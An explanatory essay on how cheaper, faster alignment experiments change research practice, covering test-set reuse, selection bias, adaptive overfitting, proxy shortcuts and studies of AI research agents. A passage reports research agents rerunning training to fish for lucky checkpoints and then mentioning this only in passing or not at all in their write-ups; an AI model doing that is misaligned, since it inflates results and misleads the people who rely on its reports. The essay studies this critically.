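# How faster and cheaper alignment experiments change research practice and its failure modes

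## Alignment experiments, evaluation sets and the ways a result can mislead

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some of the work is theoretical. In the empirical work, researchers take a language model with some unwanted behaviour, change its training or instructions, and measure whether the behaviour becomes rarer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as empirical work.

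*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a loop of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix holds elsewhere, which has been slow because it is limited by human time. In the paper's set-up, training takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the methods are proposed by research agents, AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments over many steps. A team with this set-up can run hundreds of experiments where it might once have run ten. It will probably judge them all on the same test questions, which raises the question of how far to trust the best-scoring method.

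### One experiment, many times over

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes sycophancy as giving responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Suppose a researcher wants to make a small model less sycophantic and needs a way to measure it. One common choice is to ask the model factual questions and have a simulated user object to each right answer without giving a reason ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) takes the questions the model gets right when asked alone and calculates the share it gets wrong after the objection. One minus that share is the share of right answers the model keeps, so higher is better. If the original model gets 200 questions right and keeps 120 of those answers, it scores 60%.

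The researcher now fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small, targeted dataset: say, a thousand dialogues in which an assistant politely stands by a correct answer. The new score is 68%. The researcher changes the recipe, trains again from the original model, gets 66% and throws the change away. A third recipe gets 71%, and it becomes the new starting point for further changes. (These numbers, like all those attached to this example, are invented.)

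A *run* is one pass of training or evaluation under one configuration. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that the researcher chooses before a run. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. It contrasts hyperparameters with parameters, the values that the model learns. The *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names two ways the seed affects fine-tuning: through the order of the training examples and through the starting values of the parameters. An *ablation* removes or alters one component of a method to find out what it contributes. If the third recipe added harder questions and halved the learning rate, the researcher could run it again with only one of those changes.

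*Hill-climbing* means repeatedly changing a method and keeping whatever raises a chosen score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) sets out a common version as a rule. Each round produces a handful of candidates from the current version, scores them and the current version on the same items, and adopts the candidate with the largest measured gain if that gain is above zero. The next round usually reuses the same items. The rule does not account for how noisy the gain is, so half a point counts as progress just as ten points would.

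### Training, validation and test data

The thousand dialogues are *training data*, which the model learns from directly. The questions the researcher uses to choose between recipes are a *validation set*. A *test set* is a separate batch that the researcher uses only to estimate how good the final model is. *Evaluation set* is the general term for any fixed collection of items used to score models or methods.

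The third batch is needed because the researcher learns from the validation questions, even though the model never trains on them. A score on unseen questions is a fair estimate when nothing about the model depends on those particular questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the classic method of setting data aside relies on this independence. They add that in practice people rarely use such a set only once, and they give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent case of reuse.

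Whether an evaluation set is a test set depends on how people use it, not on its label. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents hill-climb on several benchmarks (public evaluation sets with a fixed scoring method). One further benchmark is *held out*, meaning that the search neither optimises for it nor learns its scores. But for some later checks, the experimenters choose whichever leading method scores best on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that for this choice the held-out benchmark is a validation set, and the test is a separate behavioural audit that they don't use to select anything.

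### Five reasons a good score may not hold

Suppose the search ends at recipe 40 with a score of 78%, up from 60%. Another team adopts the recipe and gains far less than 18 points. At least five things could have gone wrong, alone or together, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The simplest way a result can mislead is through chance differences between seeds. If recipe 40 is trained three times with only the seed changed, the scores might be 78%, 71% and 73%. The first model may well be better than the other two, but the recipe is no better, and the other team adopted the recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) compares checking for this variation to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. The remedy is to train both recipes with more seeds and claim an improvement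 only when the difference between them is clearly larger than the spread across seeds. People often skip this because of the extra computing it takes. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, reports that retraining every model from several seeds was beyond its computing budget, and instead resamples the answers of already trained models.

Using several seeds addresses only one source of noise, though. Another is the choice of questions, since the 200 used are a sample of all those that could have been asked. If a model would keep 70% of its right answers across all such questions, its score on 200 drawn at random has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 200), and retraining with more seeds does not reduce it. A third source is the model's output, which can vary between attempts when the model picks its words partly at random. *Fine-Tuning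 Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) isolates the effect of training by setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero.

All of this noise feeds *selection bias*, the overstatement that comes from reporting the best of several noisy scores. Imagine that the researcher writes down twenty recipes on Monday, trains them all, and looks at no score until Friday. Imagine also that the recipes are equally good, each with a true value of 70%. The scores will still scatter, and the best might read 75%. Nobody has tuned anything to the questions. The researcher has simply picked the recipe whose luck was best and reported the luck as part of the result. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, describe the same effect in public rankings of language models, and stress that it persists on private benchmarks, because it comes from sampling noise.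 Keeping the questions secret would not have helped on Friday. Scoring the winner once more on fresh questions would, since there is no reason for its luck to repeat. (How large the overstatement gets, and how slowly it grows with the number of candidates, is a matter of statistical theory.)

*Adaptive overfitting* also requires later candidates to depend on earlier scores. Suppose the researcher reads through the failures after each round, finds that the model tends to give way on chemistry questions, and adds more chemistry dialogues to the training data. The score rises. But the 200 questions may happen to contain twice the proportion of chemistry found in their source. After thirty such rounds, the recipe suits the accidents of this particular set, even though the researcher has not cheated and no evaluation question has entered the training data. This can happen even if the researcher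 sees only the scores, because they carry information about the set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, says that the model and the evaluation set stop being independent once a team modifies the model in response to a score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish which candidate happened to look best on these items from how well the same search procedure would do on average if run again with new ones.

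Fresh items from the same source fix this problem too, and can be used to measure its size. Hu and Tang define *inflation* as the score on the set used for selection minus the accuracy on items kept out of it. If recipe 40 scores 78% on the old questions and 71% on new ones, its inflation is 7 points. The original model also needs to be tested on both sets. If it scores 60% on the old questions and 62% on the new ones, the true gain is closer to 9 points than to the 18 measured on the old questions. Hu and Tang calculate the overstatement of a gain as the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

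Selection bias and adaptive overfitting have the same remedy, but there are reasons to distinguish them. One is that selection bias is easier to correct when the list of candidates is fixed. Dwork and colleagues note that statisticians have standard techniques for multiple comparisons when they know the full set of analyses before gathering the data. An adaptive search has no such list, because the researcher would have tried different recipes if the questions had been slightly different. Another reason is that reusing questions can distort the search as well as its final report. When a candidate wins by luck, later candidates have to beat its lucky score, and a real improvement may fail to do so. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. If the researcher goes back to tuning in response to the 71%, the fresh questions also become another validation set.

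*Distribution shift* can make a result misleading even if somebody wrote the recipe once and never tuned it. The evaluation questions are short and factual, with a single objection after each, while real users may argue for six turns about a medical decision. A model can keep 71% of its answers on any number of fresh trivia questions and far fewer in those conversations, so testing on more trivia will not reveal the problem. The remedy is to test in new domains and formats, and to train on a wider range if the gain disappears there. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, sorts its held-out tests by whether the scenario, the domain or the task format is new. Its held-out benchmark for sycophancy is a different dataset with pushback over several turns.

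Testing a recipe on a new dataset is demanding, but a poor result is hard to interpret. The score may drop because the recipe had adapted to the old questions or because the new ones differ in kind. Telling these apart requires another set of new questions that match the old ones as closely as possible, and such sets are rarer than one might hope.

The last reason is that the score may never have measured the goal, which was honesty under social pressure. The share of answers kept is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property of interest. A model that never changed its answers would score 100%, but it would also keep a wrong answer after a user produced a good reference showing the error. Never changing an answer is a *shortcut*, a way to raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Another shortcut is possible because the score counts only questions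 that the model first answers correctly. A recipe that damaged the model's knowledge of hard questions could raise the score by leaving mainly easy questions, on which the model's answers are harder to shift.

More seeds or fresh questions would not expose the obstinate model, and new domains might not either, since it could be equally obstinate about medicine. Exposing it requires a better measure. Ma and colleagues add a second rate, the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when someone supplies real evidence. An obstinate model scores badly on this rate. Even together, the two rates cover only part of what people mean by sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks, one for abandoning correct answers under rebuttal, one for echoing the user's opinions and one for excessively protecting the user's self-image. A model could improve on the first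 benchmark without becoming any less flattering.

### What grows with the number of attempts

Of the ways a result can mislead, only selection bias and adaptive overfitting grow directly with the number of attempts on one evaluation set. Trying twenty recipes gives more chances of a lucky score than trying five, and thirty rounds of feedback reveal more about the set's quirks than three. Running more experiments doesn't change the noise between seeds, the difference between trivia questions and real conversations, or the difference between keeping answers and being honest.

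But more search makes a shortcut more likely to turn up. Suppose that one recipe in a hundred produces the obstinate model. Ten independent tries will include at least one such recipe about 10% of the time, and three hundred tries will about 95% of the time. Keeping the top-scoring recipe will then tend to select the shortcut, even if no one intends to game the benchmark. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) links this worry to Goodhart's law, the warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measure.

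Cheap runs also make some of the remedies practical. A researcher who could run only one seed can now run five, along with ablations that used to be postponed. But somebody still has to write or find fresh items, new domains and better measures and check that they work, and faster training runs do not speed this up. Before admitting a benchmark, for example, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 of its items and 25 model responses by hand.

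The first question is what researchers and research agents do differently once runs are cheap. The second is whether the change makes their results less trustworthy, or whether the extra checks make up for the extra searching.

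## How researchers and research agents work when runs are cheap

The cost of a run has four parts: computing time, calls to language models, people's time, and evaluation. These costs have not all fallen at the same rate, and whichever stays expensive limits how many runs a team can use.

### What a run costs

The simplest way to save computing time is to test ideas on small models. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha puts the cost of training a small language model with nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's public codebase, at $48 on eight high-end graphics processors. Alignment researchers can often pay less because they tend to fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. If we assume a processor rents for $3 an hour, each of Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs would cost $1.50. Adapter fine-tuning saves more by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the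 model's original ones unchanged. This takes less memory, so a model that would otherwise need several processors may fit on one. With hosted training, researchers send a dataset and a configuration to a company that runs the machines. This mostly saves the time people would have spent on setup.

Experiments use model calls when an agent writes code or when a model plays the user or grades answers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. But agents make many calls, and the agents Anthropic ran on one alignment problem cost about $22 an hour each.

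Whether computing or model calls cost more depends on the experiment. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, where training and evaluation on GPUs account for most of the cost and the waiting. The team therefore rations GPU experiments and lets the agent use model calls to check each proposal before running it. This would make less sense for a five-minute run, where checking a proposal could cost more than running a flawed one.

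Coding agents save people's time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a group that measures AI capabilities, randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them each eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. A faster script also makes every later run cheaper, so one saving can lead to another. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging training systems to running experiments. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models produce per researcher has more than doubled, though this measures how much the researchers use the model rather than how much more research they finish.

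Evaluation takes little human effort when a program can do the scoring. Automated audits extend this to behaviour that a program can't score. One model talks to the model under test in many scenarios and another grades the transcripts, which saves researchers hours of reading. Somebody still has to check that the grades measure what they are supposed to.

Cutting the cost of one part of a run therefore cuts the total by a smaller proportion. Suppose a $100 run consists of $60 for training, $15 for the agent's model calls and $25 for evaluation. If training becomes ten times cheaper, the run still costs $46. The total can reach $5 only if all three costs fall.

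### What $2,000 buys

If the sycophancy researcher from the earlier example has $2,000 (the numbers are again invented), they can do 20 runs at $100 each or 400 at $5 each.

Suppose the best recipe has five components that can each be on or off, and the researcher wants to know which ones matter. There are 32 combinations, so a full ablation with five seeds for each takes 160 runs. Those runs would have cost $16,000 at the old price, eight times the budget. They now cost $800, which leaves enough for 240 more runs.

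A smaller design removes one component at a time from the full recipe. It needs six configurations and 30 runs, which cost $3,000 or $150. But if two components do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would ruin the recipe. The full design reveals this. It also gets more out of each run, since every component's average effect comes from comparing 80 runs that include it with 80 that don't. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, training noise gives that comparison a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.9 points for the smaller design's comparison of five runs with five.

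The researcher could instead spend the same money on testing more recipes. With 400 runs, they can try 80 recipes with five seeds each, or 400 recipes with one seed each. If they try 400, the winner's score will probably contain more luck. A lower price per run makes extra seeds and extra recipes equally cheaper.

Extra seeds also run into a limit. Take a recipe that keeps 70% of its right answers, and again let scores vary by 3 points between seeds. If the same questions are hard for every seed, the variance of the average score is roughly the seed variance divided by the number of seeds, plus 0.7 × 0.3 divided by the number of questions. The square root gives the standard error, here in percentage points:

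| Seeds | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

On 200 questions, going from five seeds to twenty takes four times as much compute but barely reduces the uncertainty, because 3.2 points of it come from the choice of questions, and extra seeds don't reduce that part.

Two recipes are easier to compare on the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. If two equally good models get different results on 10% of the 200 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, against 4.6 if each model had its own questions. The remaining error comes from how well each recipe happens to suit these particular questions. Choosing the top scorer favors recipes that happen to suit them, and running more seeds doesn't average this out.

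The researcher's time is also limited. At fifteen minutes per result, reading the results of 400 runs takes 100 hours. Either the researcher sees most results only as numbers, or an agent reads them and decides what to try next.

### Five-minute runs

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, has an agent run experiments in a loop. According to VentureBeat, the agent gets a short training script for a small language model and a fixed amount of compute for each run, typically five minutes on one graphics processor. It changes the script, trains the model and checks the validation loss, measured here in bits per byte of text the model has not trained on. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another.

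In one overnight session the agent ran 126 experiments and reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then left it running for two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that it ran about 700 experiments, 20 of which yielded improvements. Applying all 20 changes to a larger model cut training time by 11%.

The rule is the simplest form of hill-climbing. It has no margin for noise and doesn't require a second seed before the agent accepts a change, so the agent uses nearly all the savings to try new candidates. A user on the project's GitHub page asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. According to adlrocha, Karpathy acknowledged the problem in the discussion and said that "these things are fragile", because some gains from one session had not reappeared in the next. VentureBeat quotes a more confident reply from Karpathy, that the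 gains are "real and substantial", but he was answering someone else, who had asked whether such a small drop in loss was noticeable.

Both replies could be right. If the agent had kept only lucky changes, we wouldn't expect them to speed up a larger model, so the 11% speedup is decent evidence that the search found something. It is weaker evidence about any single change, and it doesn't show how much of the overnight fall in loss would hold up on fresh text. The number of experiments isn't a good guide to how much the agent learned, either. In one user's overnight run, reported by VentureBeat, 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed.

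Some critics told Karpathy that this was old news. Companies have for years used AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments is far more powerful. If so, it also matters for how much to trust the scores. A purely random search is mainly prone to selection bias, while an agent that reads its past scores before each proposal can overfit adaptively as well. (So can the evolutionary methods that some AutoML systems use.)

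Karpathy also wrote that agents can work this way on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a more efficient proxy. Many alignment benchmarks qualify. But a sycophancy score can rise for reasons that have little to do with honesty, whereas validation loss is close to what autoresearch is meant to improve.

### Thirty published methods in one production system

Zhuang and colleagues had an agent adapt methods from 30 published papers to Kuaishou's recommendation model. For each method, the agent went through several rounds of changing the code, training and evaluating. A later round beat the first for 26 of the methods, but the last round scored below an earlier best for 22. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that continued experimentation often finds improvements that later changes then partly or wholly undo.

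That may well be what happened, but noise could produce similar counts. If each method went through five equally good rounds whose scores differed only by luck, the first round would score best for a fifth of the 30 methods, and a later round would beat it for the other 24. Likewise, the last round would fall below an earlier one for 24 methods. The observed counts, 26 and 22, are close to these. The size of the differences also matters, and noise may be small in a system of this scale. Live use provides better evidence that some gains were real, because candidates from the full workflow outperformed the models already in service.

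On either reading, it would be a mistake to treat the last version as the result of the search, or to report the best round without rerunning it. Zhuang and colleagues respond by storing individual findings. Before a round can count as evidence, the code must do what the agent proposed, the run must finish, the comparison must follow the evaluation protocol, and the adapted method must keep the mechanism that defined it in the original paper. The system then checks whether the change caused the result. It saves only well-supported fixes and warnings for reuse, each with the conditions under which it holds. This is one way to use inexpensive agent time other than generating more candidates.

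### Whether judgement keeps pace

The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other asked for a way to detect distribution shift in models for tabular data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU budget.

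The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

A shortage of runs doesn't explain this, because both agents finished with more than half of their model-call budget unused. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The graders objected to small, hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that went far beyond the tests. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for research agents.

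The agents did use some runs to check their findings. The personas agent repeated a negative finding on models of several sizes, at about seven GPU-hours per seed (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). It also compared its method with a rival under an equal training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. Cheap runs are supposed to make such checks possible, but the agents applied them to claims that the graders found of limited interest, and neither agent went back to look for a better question or approach.

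More feedback didn't help either. The agents could send drafts to three AI reviewers, two of them free and one at $60 a review. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Expert grading took days per paper, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

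Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the graders' verdicts overlapped with the AI reviews, so it is hard to attribute them to bias alone. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol also went badly. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were too small to support a conclusion, as were those of the first agent, which had underspent.

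*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for its slower training and excluded the parts that fell outside the task's scope.

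The way the agents used their spare runs is more worrying than the low scores. When progress stalled, both reran nearly identical training and let random variation improve the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns at all.

Honest researchers also rerun the same configuration to measure training noise. If five seeds score 70, 71, 69, 74 and 71, the average is 71 and the spread shows how far to trust it. Reporting only the 74 from those same runs introduces selection bias. Cheap runs make both practices easier, and a reader can tell them apart only if the write-up lists all the runs.

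Kirgis and colleagues looked for this sort of gaming and found no significant amount. Their agents dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because both used GPT-5.6 Sol. It fished for lucky runs in Epoch AI's test, yet reported a negative finding on one of Kirgis and colleagues' questions. The task may matter more, because a lucky run can help an agent that is trying to raise a number more than one whose draft goes to critical reviewers.

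The two studies also seem to disagree about execution. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents completed the engineering but showed poor judgement. Owen and Bye think that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, because newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, started to implement the human method and abandoned it after several negative experiments. It is debatable whether that counts as bad engineering, because deciding how many failures justify dropping a promising idea is a judgement about evidence, and the agents of Kirgis and colleagues got the same decision wrong.

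### Whether lower costs caused the change

None of these records has a comparison group whose runs were expensive. Autoresearch combined very short runs with an agent that could write the code, and its results depend on both. Agents also improved quickly between 2023 and 2026, so comparing those years would mix the effect of cheaper runs with the effect of better agents.

A control group is hard to find even for the simpler question of whether AI tools speed people up. In its trial, METR (2026) found that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. That probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was, and METR considers the data unreliable. The later pilot with the fine-tuning script avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model and randomising which one. This design is sound for comparing models, but it doesn't vary the price of a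 run.

Company records are no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. One commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas at lower cost while finding good ones "about as often as before". If that is typical, most of the extra attempts fail, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

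The nearest thing to a direct test of cheaper runs is a benchmark that varies the budget. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher with more compute and data on FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs. A larger budget resembles a lower price in that both allow more runs. But the higher scores could come from extra data, larger runs or more runs, and they don't show whether the agents spent the money on seeds or on candidates. Isolating the effect of price would require giving the same agents the same alignment task and the same $2,000 budget, charging some of them $5 a run and others $100, and then scoring the winning methods on fresh questions.

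## What theory says about reusing one test set

Extra runs inflate the best score by an amount that depends on when the researcher chose the candidates. If the researcher listed them all before seeing any score, the inflation grows very slowly with the length of the list. If later candidates depend on earlier scores, a few hundred runs can make a score badly misleading, although this seems to happen much less in ordinary research than it could.

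### Picking the best from a fixed list

Suppose an evaluation set has 500 items and every candidate has a true accuracy of 80%, which gives each score a standard error of 1.8 points. On average, luck alone inflates the best score by this many points:

| Candidates | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

Searching through a hundred times as many candidates only doubles the overstatement, because very lucky scores are so rare. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a candidate scores t standard errors above its true value falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The luckiest of k candidates lands at about the value of t where k × e^(−t²/2) equals one, which is √(2 ln k). This estimate is a little high for lists of this length (3.7 standard errors for 1,000 candidates, where the exact figure is 3.2), but it has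 the right shape, with each further tenfold increase in candidates adding less than the one before. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so four times as many items would halve every figure in the table.

The right-hand column is lower because the scores of candidates that fail the same items rise and fall together, so only the luck they don't share can put one ahead. At a correlation of 0.9, that unshared luck is a tenth of the variance. The square root of a tenth is 0.32, so each figure falls to about a third. Two candidates this similar would differ on only about 16 of the 500 items, with one right and the other wrong. Small variations on one fine-tuning recipe may well be that similar, but recipes from agents told to try unrelated ideas probably aren't.

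### What one adaptive step can do

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that inflates a score much faster. Suppose a researcher has a test set of 1,000 yes-or-no items and 100 "models" that answer by tossing coins. Each model has a true accuracy of 50%, but its score will usually be a point or two higher or lower. Whenever a model scores below 50%, the researcher reverses all its answers. Every model now scores at least 50%, and the average is 51.3%. (Blum and Hardt discard the low scorers instead, which also works but wastes some information.) The researcher then builds a final model that answers each item by a majority vote of the 100.

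Each item now gets about 51.3 correct votes out of 100, give or take 5, so the vote is right about 60% of the time, even though the researcher saw only 100 scores and never an answer key. On fresh items the vote is right 50% of the time, because the scores contain no information about them.

| Guessers | Best single guesser | Majority vote | Either one on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
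| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The best single guesser's lead grows in proportion to √(log k / n), where k is the number of guessers and n the number of items. The vote's lead grows faster with k, in proportion to √(k/n), until it gets large. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call a closely related attack adaptive only in a weak sense, because no guesser depends on any other and only the final combination uses the scores. One adaptive step is therefore enough to produce the faster growth.

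Few researchers would do this on purpose, but some come close by accident. Suppose someone tries 100 small changes to a recipe one at a time, then combines every change that raised the score. If none of the changes has a real effect, the combined recipe contains only changes that raised the score by chance, much like the vote. The effects of fine-tuning probably don't add up as neatly as votes do, so the inflation would be smaller.

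After k rounds of testing on n items, the error can't get much worse than √(k/n), because the number of possible candidates is limited. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so a researcher who always reacts to the same scores in the same way has one possible first candidate, up to 1,001 possible second candidates and about a million possible third ones. Dwork and colleagues borrow the phrase "garden of forking paths" for this. The researcher follows only one path, but the test items determined which one, so the result carries the risk of a comparison among all of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible candidates after k rounds at (n+1)^(k−1), the logarithm of which is roughly k log n. Replacing log k with k log n in √(log k / n) gives √(k log n / n), which is the worst case apart from the factor of log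 n.

*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) points out that this guarantee is no better than the one from splitting the test set into k pieces and using each once. With 500 items and 50 candidates, that means ten items per candidate.

### The limit on any general remedy

Instead of reporting exact scores, the organiser of a test set could round them, add noise to them or refuse some requests. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no scheme that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n² adaptively chosen questions about a test set of n examples. Steinke and Ullman proved this in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), strengthening a result from Hardt and Ullman's *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014).

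*Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) explains how the attack behind these results works. The attacker asks roughly n² questions, designed so that accurate answers reveal most of the items in the test set. The last question is about a quantity that is zero for all those items and nonzero for the rest of the population. A scheme that uses only its own items will answer zero, which is wrong. The attack succeeds against such schemes however much computing power they have. The cryptographic assumption extends the result to other efficient schemes.

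For 500 items, n² is 250,000, far more than the 400 runs that $2,000 bought in the earlier example. But 400 runs may still be unsafe, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and gives only an upper limit for the best possible scheme. Most teams use exact scores, which can fail after far fewer runs. Dwork and colleagues found an algorithm that can answer almost exponentially many questions, but its running time grows with the number of possible data points, which is astronomical for text.

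Practical remedies avoid the limit by offering weaker guarantees. Thresholdout uses up its limited protection against overfitting only when a result from the training data fails to hold on the test set, and the Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best candidate so far.

### Thresholdout

The simplest remedy is to specify the whole experiment in advance, so that no choice depends on earlier results. Hardt mentions this practice, called preregistration, as the standard proposal. But researchers then couldn't learn from one run before designing the next, which is much of the reason to run hundreds of them.

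Thresholdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, lets researchers keep adapting. They can do anything they like with a training set, but they can reach a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm:

1. The researcher submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both sets and compares the gap with a threshold, for example 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
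3. If the gap is smaller than the threshold, the algorithm returns the training-set value.
4. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout value plus noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

In most rounds, the researcher therefore learns only that scores on the two sets roughly agree. The coin-tossing attack would be almost useless. A random guesser scores about 50% on both sets, so the algorithm would usually return the training score, which contains no information about the holdout items.

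Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data with a procedure that many analysts would consider careful. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 attributes, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set. It then kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was large enough in both, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, this classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but 50% on fresh data. The holdout score was too high because the analyst had used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to grade the classifier.

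When the same analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, as the threshold would suggest. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The noise reduces overfitting, which depends on tiny differences in score. The coin-tossing attack depends on whether each guesser scored slightly above or below half. If the organiser added noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score, the researcher would often reverse the wrong guessers, and the vote of 100 would reach about 53% on the test set instead of 60%. A researcher could average this noise away by asking the same question many times, so a scheme also needs either a budget or noise that grows with the number of questions.

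Dwork and colleagues make this precise with *differential privacy*, a standard for protecting personal records. A procedure meets it at level ε if swapping any single item in the dataset changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. An overfitted candidate gets its score from the particular items in the set. If no single item can noticeably affect which candidate the researcher chooses, the candidate can't have adapted much to any of them. Dwork and colleagues prove that when the whole selection process is private at level ε, the chance that the chosen candidate's score differs from its true value by more than ε is at most 6e^(−ε²n). For 10,000 items and ε = 0.03, that is less than one in a thousand. The guarantee also covers anything the researcher does with the answers afterwards, since processing private answers further can't make them less private.

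In theory, Thresholdout can handle a number of questions exponential in n, the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of results over the threshold grows no faster than n². But the constants can make this limit small at ordinary sizes. The simpler of the two formulas for the limit is τ²n, where τ is the tolerated error. The experiment used 10,000 items and τ = 0.01, for which this formula allows only one result over the threshold. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that they used less noise than their proof requires. So the experiment shows that the method can work at ordinary sizes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

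### The Ladder

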